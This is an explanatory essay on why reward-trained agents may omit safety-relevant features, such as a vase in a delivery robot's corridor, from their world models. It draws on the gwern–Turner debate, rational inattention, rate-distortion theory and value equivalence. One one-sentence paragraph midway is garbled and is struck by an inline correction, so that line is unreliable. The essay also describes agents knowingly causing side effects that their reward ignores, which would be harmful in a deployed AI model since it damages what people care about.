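# Reward-limited world models and the safety-relevant features they leave out

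## How a reward can leave part of the world out of an agent's model

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, to act. The agent takes actions and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the results. Training then makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and they now also use it on language models that carry out tasks on a computer.

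A reward measures only what its designers thought to include, and people usually care about more than that. For example, they want a delivery robot to deliver parcels without damaging the furniture. If only deliveries earn points, training puts no pressure on the robot to keep track of the furniture. The robot may then learn a model of the building that leaves out the furniture, and drive into it. It is less clear how often this happens in practice and what prevents it.

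### Policies, values and world models

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out the standard formal picture. At each step, the world is in some state. The agent receives an observation, which may show only part of that state, and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and a reward function assigns the step a number. The agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, which maps everything the agent has observed and done so far to a probability for each possible next action. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

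The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows the policy. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes value iteration, a simple algorithm that works on values directly. It keeps a table with one estimate per state and repeatedly passes each estimate back to the states that lead there, so a large reward gradually raises the estimates for states many steps before it. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy itself, making well-rewarded actions more likely. They don't need to explicitly predict what the world will look like next, so engineers call them model-free.

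An agent with a camera uses a neural network to turn its history of observations into a set of internal numbers, called the *representation*, and computes its actions and predictions from those numbers. Two different histories can produce the same representation. The agent then acts with the same probabilities in both, even if the difference matters a great deal to someone else.

Researchers have applied the term *world model* to learned simulators, video generators and much else, and Zhu notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. In the broad sense, a world model is whatever in an agent predicts how the world changes when the agent acts, whether it is a separate component or implicit in the policy. No such model covers everything. Zhu points out that a model needs to include only the properties relevant to its purpose. A weather model, for example,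 captures the parts of atmospheric physics that bear on forecasts. When an agent is trained on reward alone, the reward determines the purpose of its world model.

### A robot, a wet floor and a vase

Suppose a robot delivers one parcel a day and can take either a short corridor or a detour. It earns 10 points for a delivery through the corridor and 9.8 for one by the detour. On 1% of days the corridor floor is wet, and if the robot goes that way it slips and loses 5 points. A vase stands in the corridor on half of all days, independently of whether the floor is wet. The robot breaks the vase if it passes, but this does not change its reward.

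The state of the floor is a *reward-relevant feature*, a fact about the world whose value affects the reward the agent can expect. The state of the vase does not affect that reward, but it is a *safety-relevant feature*, a fact that people want the agent to take into account whether or not the reward does. Breaking the vase is a *side effect*, a change the agent causes that its task did not call for and that people would object to.

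| Policy | Average points per day | Vases broken per 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Always the corridor | 9.950 | 50 |
| Always the detour | 9.800 | 0 |
| Corridor unless the floor is wet | 9.998 | 49.5 |
| Corridor unless a vase stands there | 9.875 | 0 |
| Corridor unless wet floor or vase | 9.899 | 0 |

Detecting the wet floor earns the robot 0.01 × (5 − 0.2) = 0.048 points a day more than always taking the corridor, which is about half a percent of its daily reward. If the penalty for detection, in computation or anything else that counts against the agent, is larger than this gain, the robot does better without it. Detecting the vase adds nothing to the reward. The best policy for the reward breaks a vase on almost every day that one is there, although sparing them all would lower the robot's reward by only about 0.1 points a day, or 1%.

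Changing the reward to penalise broken vases can stop the robot from breaking them without teaching it anything about vases. Zhu mentions that a robot's reward may include safety alongside task success, time and energy, and designers who had thought of vases could add such a penalty. At 1 point per vase, the score for always taking the corridor falls to 9.45 points, below the 9.8 for always taking the detour. Learning to tell vase days from other days would add only another 0.075 points. A robot that always takes the detour breaks no vases even if it has no representation of them, so good behaviour is poor evidence of what an agent represents.

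### The dispute over impoverished world models

The general form of the argument was stated sharply in a 2023 exchange on the forum LessWrong between gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, and Alex Turner, the AI alignment researcher who wrote the essay on reward cited above. They were discussing a neural network that plays Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs by turning them over. The network was trained only to predict the next move in lists of moves from random legal games, and it never received a picture of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that it nevertheless computes the board internally, as a record of which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), seven different language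 models trained on Othello moves also acquired the board layout, so the finding does not depend on one architecture.

Predicting legal moves in Othello depends on the whole board, but winning may depend on only part of it. A reader asked whether a strong player could inherit a good world model if one first trained a network on legal moves, froze the part that computes the board, and then trained further layers to play well. gwern expected this to fail in the limit, because a fully optimised player has no use for parts of the board that cannot affect the result. Further training would work around or eliminate the network's knowledge of those parts, even if it came from training on legal moves. All such players would end up value-equivalent, which roughly means that their models match the real game in value and possibly in little else. gwern wrote that the final agent may have an "arbitrarily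 impoverished world model". In gwern's example, a version of Othello has a button labelled "win" that is available on the first turn, and the optimal agent learns to press it without learning anything about Othello.

The button example shows that an agent can play optimally while ignorant of the game. But the button makes the game trivial, so the example doesn't show how much an agent could leave out of its model on a harder task. gwern also pointed to a sister network trained on good moves instead of random ones, which seemed to have a much worse model of the board. That network also learned by predicting moves rather than from reward, so it is weak evidence for a claim about reward.

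Turner doubted that the limit tells us much about systems people will build. He asked for convergence results that apply to networks this expressive, and for a reason to think that stopping training early, as developers do, makes no practical difference. He added that many settings of a network's weights can produce the same optimal policy, some using a world model and others using rules of thumb.

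That last point seems to me-free observers and partisans alike hard to avoid.

*[Correction: strike the preceding one-sentence paragraph, which is garbled. The text continues here.]*

Turner's last point limits gwern's argument. Reward scores actions, so a robot that represents the vase and drives through it gets the same reward as one that does not represent the vase and takes the same path. An optimal agent may therefore lack the feature, but it does not have to. It would have to only if representing the feature used up capacity. In the Othello network, the board takes up 128 of the 512 dimensions in the main internal channel. A network with no other task can spare those dimensions, but one that needed them for something else would come under pressure to reclaim them.

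In reply, gwern conceded that outside simple problems like Othello, most agents will not converge fully and will keep traces of what they learned earlier. If someone put GPT-5 (then unreleased) in control of a robot, gwern doubted that training would ever go far enough to remove most of the knowledge irrelevant to reward, because the model has so much capacity. Audits of language-model agents now provide evidence about that prediction. gwern expected more to be missing from small specialised models distilled from a large one, which are trained to reproduce its behaviour with less computation. Such a model might discard much of what the large model represented, or never learn it. Anyone who then tried to attach a safety rule to the model's internal concept of a vase, for example, might find no such concept.

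gwern's extreme case was the chess endgame table, which lists the best play for every position with few pieces left and contains no human concepts of chess. The example shows that perfect play needs no explanation of the game. It is less apt as a picture of a blind spot, since the table has a separate entry for every position and so loses no detail of the board.

Unfinished training can also leave gaps. Turner argues that convergence theorems don't carry over to real agents because the theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. The robot has a mild version of this problem. If floors are wet on 1% of days, the chance of meeting no wet floors in the first 100 days is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a robot trained for that long may have no experience of a feature its reward depends on. Stopping early can therefore leave an agent with irrelevant knowledge from previous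 training and without relevant knowledge it has yet to learn.

### Blind spots and unused knowledge

A robot that drives through the vase may have no representation of it, which is a *blind spot*, or it may represent the vase but ignore it when computing its route, which is *unused knowledge*. We can't tell these two cases apart by looking at the broken vase. In a third case, the robot represents the vase and the representation affects its route.

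Researchers can tell these apart with two measurements. In the first, they train a *probe*, a small classifier, on the agent's internal activations to test whether it can read a feature from them. In the second, an intervention, they change the agent's internal signal for the feature without changing the world, and check whether the agent's actions change.

| Case | Can a probe read the vase? | Does editing the vase signal change the route? |
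|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | No | There is no signal to edit |
| Unused knowledge | Yes | No |
| Used | Yes | Yes |

The Othello network belongs in the bottom row. Nanda and colleagues could control its behaviour with simple vector arithmetic on the board representation. When Nanda flipped the recorded owner of a disc, the network tended to output moves that were legal on the altered board, although the edits did not always work perfectly.

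Both measurements can mislead. A powerful probe may compute the feature itself from raw input that passes through the network, which makes the agent appear to have knowledge it lacks. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and running them on an untrained network for comparison. A probe can also fail when the feature is present. Early linear probes on the Othello network, which classified discs as black or white, got about 20% of squares wrong, which suggested that the network had no simple encoding of the board. The network did have one, but it encoded discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead. Similarly, an edit may change nothing because a second copy of the signal remains elsewhere in the network.

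An agent can use information about an object and still behave badly. A robot might use the vase as a landmark for finding the corridor. Editing the signal for the vase would then change the robot's route, but the robot would still break the vase.

This distinction determines which remedy might work. gwern observed that developers can stop a network from forgetting the state of the world by including reconstruction of that state in the training objective. This is an *auxiliary prediction objective*, an extra training loss for predicting something other than reward, such as the next camera image. It could give the robot a representation of the vase, but it would not change the rewards. The robot would still earn 0.2 more points by taking the corridor than by taking the detour, so it could still break vases.

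## Rational inattention: when ignoring a feature is the best policy

A wet-floor detector is worth 0.048 points a day to the delivery robot, so whether the robot should have one depends on the resources detection uses. In 2003, the economist Christopher Sims proposed a theory of this trade-off in people, called *rational inattention*, to explain why they respond slowly to freely available information. In this theory, an agent could learn anything about its surroundings, but processing information takes effort, so it chooses to learn only what is worth the effort.

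### Choosing what to know and what to do

In their survey *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) present the model as a decision in two stages. The world is in some state x, and the agent starts with a probability for each possible state. It first chooses what kind of signal to receive. Any signal is allowed, including one that is precise about some states and vague about others. It then receives the signal, updates its probabilities and takes the action y with the highest expected payoff U(y, x). It plans both stages together so as to maximise

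expected payoff − λ × I(y; x).

Here I(y; x) is the *mutual information* between the action and the state, the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, H(x) = −Σ g(x) log g(x), where g(x) is the probability of state x. Mutual information is the entropy of the state minus the average entropy that remains once the action is known. The *attention cost* λ is the penalty per unit of mutual information. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, so the robot's λ is in points per nat. An agent that takes the same action in every state has zero mutual information and therefore no penalty.

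A vase stands in the corridor on half of all days, so its presence has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The floor is wet on only 1% of days, so whether it is wet has an entropy of just 0.056 nats, and someone who always guesses "dry" is right 99% of the time. The robot would therefore need about twelve times as much information to track the vase perfectly as to track the wet floor.

The formula refers to actions rather than signals because an optimal agent never pays for two signals that lead to the same action. Matějka and McKay prove this in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), and they work out how such an agent behaves when it has a fixed list of actions. In state x it takes action i with probability

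P(i | x) = P(i) e^(U(i,x)/λ) / Σⱼ P(j) e^(U(j,x)/λ).

P(i) is how often the agent takes action i, averaged across states, and it is part of the solution. The rule combines the payoff in the actual state with the agent's habit, P(i). When λ is high, the exponentials are all close to 1 and the agent mostly follows habit. As λ falls towards zero, the agent takes the best action in almost every case. Its mistakes tend to be ones that lose little payoff. In an example from Maćkowiak and colleagues, an employer rarely turns away an outstanding applicant but often misjudges a marginal one.

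P(i) can also be zero, which means the agent never takes action i in any state. To check whether an action belongs in this group, one computes the average of e^(U(i,x)/λ) / Σⱼ P(j) e^(U(j,x)/λ) over all states, weighted by their prior probabilities. The average is exactly 1 for every action the agent sometimes takes and at most 1 for any action it never takes. An average above 1 would mean that the action does so well in certain states that the agent should learn to recognise them.

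### The wet floor and the vase with a price on attention

Let the hazard occur with probability p and cost the robot L points, and let the detour cost c points. If the robot always takes the corridor, the denominator contains only the corridor's term, and the detour stays out of consideration when

p·e^((L−c)/λ) + (1−p)·e^(−c/λ) ≤ 1.

For the wet floor, p = 0.01, L = 5 and c = 0.2. At λ = 1 the left side is about 2.03, so the robot attends to the floor. At λ = 3 it is about 0.98, so the robot takes the corridor every day without checking. The robot stops attending at λ ≈ 2.08. Solving the choice rule for three values of λ gives the following behaviour. The scores exclude the attention cost.

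| Attention cost λ | Detours on wet days | Detours on dry days | Average points per day | Vases broken per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 9.950 | 50 |
| 1 | 86% | 3.9% | 9.983 | 47.7 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 0.2% | 9.998 | 49.4 |

At λ = 1, the penalty for perfect knowledge of the floor would be 0.056 points a day, more than the 0.048 points that knowledge would add, so a robot that had to choose between a perfect detector and none would choose none. The robot in the model instead uses a noisy signal of 0.023 nats, which adds 0.033 points. It misses 14% of wet floors and takes some needless detours. There is therefore a range between full attention and none in which the robot represents the hazard poorly.

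Small changes in the stakes can move a feature across the threshold. At λ = 3, raising the loss from 5 points to a little over 6.2 makes the robot attend to the floor. Rarity can make the robot ignore it: at λ = 1, the robot stops checking once floors are wet on fewer than about 0.15% of days, even though each fall still loses 5 points. Maćkowiak and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why people and governments prepare too little for rare events such as financial crises and pandemics.

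For the vase, L = 0, and the left side of the condition shrinks to e^(−c/λ). This is below 1 at every positive λ, so the robot never takes the detour to avoid the vase. The number of broken vases in the table varies slightly only because detours for wet floors sometimes happen to spare one. Making attention easier, with a better camera or a faster processor, stops the robot from neglecting the wet floor but not the vase.

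With a penalty of 1 point per broken vase, the detour becomes the robot's better default, and the robot considers the corridor only when λ is below about 0.3. The penalty makes the vase relevant to reward, but the robot looks for it only if knowing whether it is there increases reward enough to justify the attention.

The vase result also assumes that vases and wet floors are independent. If the cleaner moved the vase into the corridor after mopping, the vase would be a sign of a wet floor. A robot that could see vases more easily than puddles would then have a reason to look for the vase.

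### Many features at once

Real agents track many quantities, and each can get more or less attention. In the standard version, every feature follows a bell curve with variance σ², and a mistaken estimate costs w times the squared error. The weight w combines the size of the stakes with how strongly the best action depends on the feature. Reducing the variance from σ² to v costs (λ/2) log(σ²/v), so the agent minimises

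w·v + (λ/2) log(σ²/v).

Setting the derivative to zero gives v = λ/(2w). The agent studies the feature until this much uncertainty remains, and if it starts with less, it does not study the feature at all. The share of the variance that it removes is

ξ = max(0, 1 − λ/(2wσ²)),

so a feature gets attention only if 2wσ² > λ. The table applies this to three features with a variance of 1.

| Feature | Weight w | Variance removed at λ = 1 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 0.1 |
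|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the parcel | 2 | 75% | 88% | 98% |
| Slope of the floor | 0.3 | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| Position of the vase | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the penalty on attention falls, the model adds features in decreasing order of wσ². It never adds a feature with zero weight, however much that feature varies. For example, moving the vase to a new place every hour would make its position less predictable but give the robot no more reason to track it.

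This calculation assumes that the agent studies each feature separately. Maćkowiak and colleagues show that an agent free to choose any signal saves attention by observing features in combination. If the best speed depends on a weighted sum of parcel weight and slope, the agent takes one noisy reading of the sum and never learns either quantity by itself. A person looking for "slope" inside such an agent would find only imprecise information about it, although slope affects the reward.

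The exact thresholds depend on using entropy to measure information. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) replace entropy with a wider class of information costs and obtain correspondingly different choice rules. With another cost function, the robot might stop checking the floor at a λ other than 2.08. Its neglect of the vase depends less on this choice, because it requires only that knowing about the vase adds some information cost.

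### Learning agents with limited capacity

Sims's agent knows how the world works and is uncertain only about its current state. A reinforcement learning agent also has to learn how the world works, and a complete model may be too large for it to store. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) ask which simplified model such an agent should try to learn. They use *rate-distortion theory*, the branch of information theory that studies how much one can compress information for a given loss of fidelity.

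Let M be the true environment, about which the agent is uncertain, and M̃ a simplified one. The distortion is the largest squared error that results from using M̃ instead of M to calculate values. When it is zero, the two are value-equivalent. The rate-distortion function

R(D) = the smallest I(M; M̃) for which the expected distortion is at most D

is then the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to keep its value errors within D.

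At the start of each episode, their algorithm works out the best compression of the agent's current beliefs. The agent draws one possible environment from those beliefs, compresses it, finds the optimal policy for the compressed version and follows that policy for the whole episode. It then updates its beliefs about the true environment. The standard algorithm that this one builds on has no compression step, so it keeps trying to identify every detail of the environment.

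Arumugam and Van Roy also turn the question round and fix the agent's capacity at R bits. Let D(R) be the smallest distortion that R bits allow. Over K episodes of H steps each, the expected reward that the agent loses by not knowing the best policy from the start is at most

√(Γ·K·R) + 2·K·H·√D(R).

The square-root term is the reward lost while learning the simplified model, and its average per episode shrinks towards zero. The other term is the reward lost by simplifying, which is the same in every episode. More capacity increases the first loss and reduces the second. The bound assumes that a constant Γ limits how much reward the agent gives up for each unit of information it gains, but Arumugam and Van Roy do not prove that such a constant exists and leave this to later work. They also leave open how to run the algorithm on problems with many dimensions, so the result describes what a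 limited learner should do and is not evidence about any trained network.

Their main illustration is an agent that acts in N small worlds at once, where the nth world gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. An agent with little capacity should learn the first few worlds and ignore the rest, because each of the others contributes almost nothing. But with N = 1,000, the first 100 worlds account for at most 5.19 of a possible 7.49 in reward per step, so an agent that ignores the other 900 could lose almost a third of the total, even though none of them gives more than 0.01. The agent should leave a world that gives no reward, such as one containing only vases, out of its compressed model however much capacity it has.

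An agent can also know something but not use it because acting on it would take too much information processing. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) models this formally with a bottleneck between an agent's beliefs and its actions. The beliefs are as accurate as the evidence allows, but the agent incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of information that passes from them into its choices. In a simulation with three options of uncertain value, an agent with a λ below 0.1 used the full range of its beliefs and sometimes tried options that looked worse on average. As λ rose towards 10, the agent stopped choosing the worst-looking option, then the middle one, until it always chose the one that looked best.

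When λ rose further, the simulated agent chose at random. This cannot be the best policy under the stated objective, because always choosing the favourite also uses no information and earns more reward. The agent probably chose at random because the algorithm starts with equal probabilities and takes a limited number of steps. An agent can therefore behave as if it had no information because its optimisation stopped early, even when another policy would score higher on the objective.

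### Laboratory tests with varied stakes

Under rational inattention, people should attend more closely when more is at stake. Dean and Neligh (2018) tested this in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. Their subjects saw a screen of red and blue balls and chose between actions whose payoff depended on how many were red. The subjects knew the odds of each possible number in advance. They had no time limit, so anyone for whom attention took no effort would have counted the balls and chosen correctly every time, but the subjects generally did not.

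One of the four experiments used two possible states and two actions, and varied the reward for a correct choice. Dean and Neligh checked whether each subject's choices made the best use of the information they revealed, and whether the subject could have earned more in total by swapping the information used at one reward level with that used at another. If a subject passes both checks, their behaviour is optimal under some attention cost. Dean and Neligh found no significant violation of either condition for 81% of subjects. However, they describe the test as undemanding, and the attention costs that fitted the choices varied widely between subjects.

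Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments was a stricter test of the theory. In models where attention is fixed and choices are merely noisy, adding an option can never make people choose an existing option more often. Under rational inattention it can, because the new option may give people a reason to check a fact that turns out to favour an existing one. The experiment created such a case, and the subjects behaved broadly as rational inattention predicts.

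The entropy formula did less well. Subjects responded to higher stakes more weakly than it predicts. It also implies that people behave identically in all states with identical payoffs, which is why the robot treats corridors with and without a vase alike. But subjects behaved differently across such states. They found it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, even where the payoffs gave them no reason to separate 60 from 51. What people notice thus depends partly on what is easy to see, and details irrelevant to the payoff can affect what they do, although this does not show that people seek out such details.

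Perception can also worsen the neglect of rare events. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss an older experiment in which people made more errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place. With an entropy cost, the error rate would not have depended on how likely the place was.

Economists disagree about whether people have a fixed stock of attention or can supply more when the stakes are higher. If the stock were fixed, people could have gathered the same information at low stakes as at high stakes. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In both, people would always have done better at lower stakes with the attention they used at higher stakes, though the violation of the fixed-stock view was statistically significant in only one. Timing data also suggest that people can increase their attention by spending more time. In *Attention and Social Learning*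 (2026), subjects with high incentives spent 12 seconds longer on each task, and accuracy was 3.2 percentage points higher for every ten extra seconds.

### What people leave out when they plan

These tasks involve a single fact, whereas the experiments in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) are closer to the problem of a robot in a building. Participants moved a dot through a maze to a goal. Each maze was an 11 × 11 grid with fixed walls in the centre and seven blue obstacles, all in plain view. The experiments tested which obstacles people included in the mental picture they used for planning.

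The model scores each possible subset of obstacles. It finds the best plan for a maze containing only that subset, tests how the plan performs in the real maze, and subtracts one point for each obstacle in the subset. Each step in the maze also subtracts one point, so an obstacle is worth including if leaving it out would waste more than one step on average. As in rational inattention, the score is usefulness minus a penalty for complexity, but the penalty here is the number of obstacles instead of mutual information.

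In the first experiment, 161 people completed twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues divided the 84 obstacles into those the model would probably include and those it would probably leave out. This division predicted which obstacles people reported being aware of, with an effect size of 0.52, which is large by the usual convention. The prediction also held when the obstacles vanished at the first step, which forced people to plan the whole route in advance.

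Reports of awareness are weak evidence, since people may not remember what they noticed. Another experiment, with 78 people, used obstacles that mattered for the choice of route but lay far from it. Afterwards, participants saw two possible obstacles and chose the one they thought had been in the maze. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence. In another version, people had to uncover the obstacles one at a time with the mouse, and the model predicted which ones they looked at and for how long.

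Ho and colleagues also tested less interesting explanations. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. Another group of 80 followed a trail along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning. After the analysis accounted for both groups' answers, the model still helped explain what the planners remembered. The model was also compared with ten rival predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the route and the obstacles a standard search algorithm would run into. On each of the nine measures, removing the model's predictions from the analysis worsened the fit more than removing any rival, or all but one.

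These results are good evidence that people simplify according to what their goal requires, but weaker evidence about the stage at which they do so. Someone who cannot recall an obstacle may never have encoded it, or may have seen it, judged it harmless and forgotten it. The mouse version comes closest to separating these possibilities, because people cannot include an obstacle in their plans if they never uncover it. Some obstacles were as irrelevant to the goal as a harmless puddle, but none was like a vase, which matters for reasons other than reaching the goal. The experiments therefore do not show whether people pursuing a goal overlook other things they care about.

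### Telling inattention from indifference in drivers

If people simplify in this way, an observer might be able to infer what they overlooked from their behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) attempts this for driving. It extends the model of Ho and colleagues with biases, such as a tendency to ignore ice, and then infers the biases from drivers' routes. The drivers were all simulated, so the results concern the method and not human attention. Banerjee and colleagues call tests on human behaviour an important next step.

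In their simple grid world, a driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a cone and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carries no penalty itself, but a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4. In one example, a driver with full attention avoids both patches of ice. With a moderate bias against noticing ice, the driver crosses the first patch but still avoids the second. With a strong bias, the driver crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars. As with the robot, a large enough loss overcomes some inattention but not all of it.

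Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but the bias for parked cars less accurately. The penalty for overlooking a parked car is so large that nearly all drivers attended to parked cars whatever their bias, and so they behaved alike. An agent's behaviour in high-stakes situations may therefore reveal little to an auditor about what the agent tends to overlook when less reward depends on it.

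They also tried *inverse reinforcement learning*, a standard method that infers what reward would explain a driver's choices if the driver saw everything. The original driver had crossed ice without noticing it, and the method could account for this by adding a bonus for driving on ice. The driver it reconstructed was more erratic than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly crossed only one of two patches that the original had crossed about equally often. An observer who mistakes inattention for a preference can therefore mispredict behaviour as well as misjudge the motive.

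A last experiment tested a trained neural network's driving in ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, with all but one of the other vehicles hidden. In a highway scene, when the network could see only the car ahead that it had to pass, it drove almost as well as with a full view. When it could see only a car behind it that was irrelevant to its route, it drove straight towards the goal and crashed. To drive well in this scene, the network therefore needed to see the car ahead but little else. The experiment doesn't show what the network represented when it could see everything, and it may also have encoded the vehicles that made no difference to its driving.

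### What carries over to trained networks

Ordinary reinforcement learning has no λ, because training doesn't penalize the use of information. Engineers can add such a penalty. In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) trained a simulated manager who set wages and lost reward in proportion to the mutual information between its observations and its actions. They estimated the mutual information with a second network that learned to tell real pairs of observation and action from shuffled ones. With the penalty, the manager settled on simpler and less profitable pay schemes. In a setting with several workers, employees worked harder for almost no extra pay when the manager attended little to effort, although nobody had put that outcome into the manager's reward.

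Limited capacity could lead an agent to ignore features even without an explicit penalty on information. Sims's original model capped mutual information instead of penalizing it. Maćkowiak and colleagues explain that the two are equivalent in the static model, where λ becomes the value to the agent of one more unit of capacity. A network of fixed size is more like an agent under a cap than like the laboratory subjects, who could take more time. If the cap binds, λ is positive and the vase should disappear from the model. But λ is zero when a network has capacity to spare, as the Othello network does, and the theory then no longer predicts neglect. This fits gwern's expectation that small specialised models will leave out more than large ones.

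The theory also measures information by its effect on actions. A robot could use half its network to represent vases, and I(y; x) would not change as long as it drove the same way. The standard model therefore can't distinguish a robot that doesn't represent vases from one that does but never uses the information. The framework from Mu and colleagues can, because it can separately penalize encoding an observation and using the encoding to choose an action. A penalty on encoding gives training a reason to remove unused knowledge, while a penalty on use alone leaves it in place.

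An obvious objection to this approach is that an agent would seem to need to examine all the facts before it could know which are safe to ignore. Ho and colleagues computed their predictions by trying every subset of the seven obstacles, which is more work than planning with all of them, and they do not claim that people do this. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that the theory describes the result of long experience, in which an agent gradually learns what to look at. They expect it to work best for repeated decisions and worst for sudden, unfamiliar ones, such as when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins. The theory should therefore suit a network trained over many similar episodes, at least if training goes on long enough.

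Ignoring a feature can become a bad policy if conditions change after training. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that wrong beliefs do more harm to an inattentive agent, because its beliefs also determine what it pays attention to. Suppose that λ is 1 and the robot trains in a building where the floor is wet on 0.1% of days. This is below the 0.15% threshold, so the best policy is to ignore the floor. If the robot then moves to a building where the floor is wet on 10% of days, it averages 9.5 points in the corridor. Always taking the detour would earn 9.8, and perfect detection would earn 9.98. The robot has no signal for wetness to start using, and if its training has ended, it will not learn one from falling.

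## What theorems say an agent may drop and must keep

Under rational inattention, what an agent neglects depends on λ, the penalty for processing information. Theorems about reinforcement learning address the same question without this penalty. Some identify facts that an agent can ignore without losing any reward, and others show what an agent must have learned if it performs well on many tasks.

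### States that an agent can treat as one

A *state abstraction* sorts the states of the world into groups, and an agent that uses it treats all the states in a group as the same. Suppose the floor is dry and the robot starts the morning in one of two states: either a whole vase stands in the corridor or a broken one lies there. Whether the robot can merge the two depends on what the abstraction has to preserve. These are three common criteria, from strictest to loosest:

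- *Bisimulation* merges two states if each action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of states.
- A *value-preserving* abstraction merges them if each action has the same value in both, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.
- A *policy-preserving* abstraction merges them if the same action is best in both.

The delivery robot can merge "vase whole" and "vase broken" under all three. The corridor earns 10 points and the detour 9.8 whatever the condition of the vase. Driving through the corridor breaks the vase, but both states belong to the same group, so nothing changes in the abstract world. A robot that plans in this world cannot represent the breakage, and it loses no reward as a result.

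The robot now has a second errand in the afternoon, when it can use the vase to bring flowers to the reception desk if the vase is still whole. The table shows the whole-day value of each morning route and whether the two morning states still merge.

| Reward for the flowers | Vase whole: corridor, detour | Vase broken: corridor, detour | Bisimulation | Value-preserving | Policy-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
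| 0 | 10, 9.8 | 10, 9.8 | Merge | Merge | Merge |
| 0.1 | 10, 9.9 | 10, 9.8 | Separate | Separate | Merge |
| 2 | 10, 11.8 | 10, 9.8 | Separate | Separate | Separate |

When the flowers earn 0.1 points, the vase affects the value of the detour but not the best policy, which still breaks the vase because the corridor saves 0.2 points. An agent that stores only its best action can therefore leave the vase out of its morning decision. The best route depends on the vase only if the flowers earn more than 0.2 points. Some methods for avoiding side effects build on this idea by rewarding an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable.

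Bisimulation can also separate states that a value-preserving abstraction merges. For example, a state that leads to 10 points now has the same value as one that leads to 5 now and 5 later, if later points count in full, but bisimulation separates them because their reward sequences differ. It keeps everything that affects the sequence of future rewards, and some algorithms train representations to approximate it so that they filter out distractions. Although this criterion is strict, it still discards the vase when there is only one errand.

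### Models that only have to get values right

The criteria above compare states. *Value equivalence* compares whole models of the world, where a model consists of a reward function and the probabilities of moving from each state to the next. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it through the step that planning algorithms repeat when they calculate values. The algorithm starts with a function v that gives a provisional score to every state. It then computes a new score for each state s under a policy π:

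new score of s = average of [r + γ·v(s′)].

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The average is over the actions π might take and the states that might follow. This step is a *Bellman update*. For a given set of policies and set of functions, a model is value-equivalent to the real environment if both give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

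A false model in which vases never break still gives the correct updates if every function in the set scores states by the robot's position alone. It gives a wrong update if the set also includes a function that scores a state 1 when the vase is whole and 0 when it is broken, because the state after a drive through the corridor scores 0 in the real environment but 1 in the false model. The set of policies matters too. If it contained only "always take the detour", no update would involve driving through the corridor, and the false model would again give the correct updates.

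The set of acceptable models shrinks because each update fixes one weighted average of the unknown probabilities, much as each equation in a system removes one unknown. Let the robot be at the depot or the desk, and the vase whole or broken, which makes four states. With two actions, there are eight pairs of state and action. Each pair needs three numbers to specify the probabilities of the four possible next states, so the model has 24 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove that m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most

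|S| × (|S|·|A| − m·k)

of them free, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Two policies are enough here, such as "always the corridor" and "always the detour", because together they try both actions in every state. With one, two, three and four independent functions, the limit is then 24, 16, 8 and 0. At zero, only the true model remains.

Functions that ignore the vase cannot fix all 24 numbers. They can differ only in how they score the depot and the desk, so at most two of them are independent, and 16 of the numbers stay free. All of the model's information about the vase is in those 16 numbers.

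A planner for a single task needs only the values that policies have under the task's reward, and most functions of the state are not the value of any policy. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a model qualifies if it gives every policy in a chosen set its correct value. Even when the set contains all possible policies, many models can qualify. For example, if each state has two parts, x and y, and no policy's value depends on y, a model can give y any behaviour and still qualify. Grimm and colleagues also prove that a policy that is optimal in a model that qualifies for all policies is optimal in the real world.

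If x is the position of the robot and its parcel and y is the condition of the vase, the robot can plan perfectly even if its model wrongly predicts that broken vases repair themselves. This makes precise gwern's claim that an optimal agent's world model can be arbitrarily impoverished. The theorem permits such a model but does not require it, because the true model is also value-equivalent.

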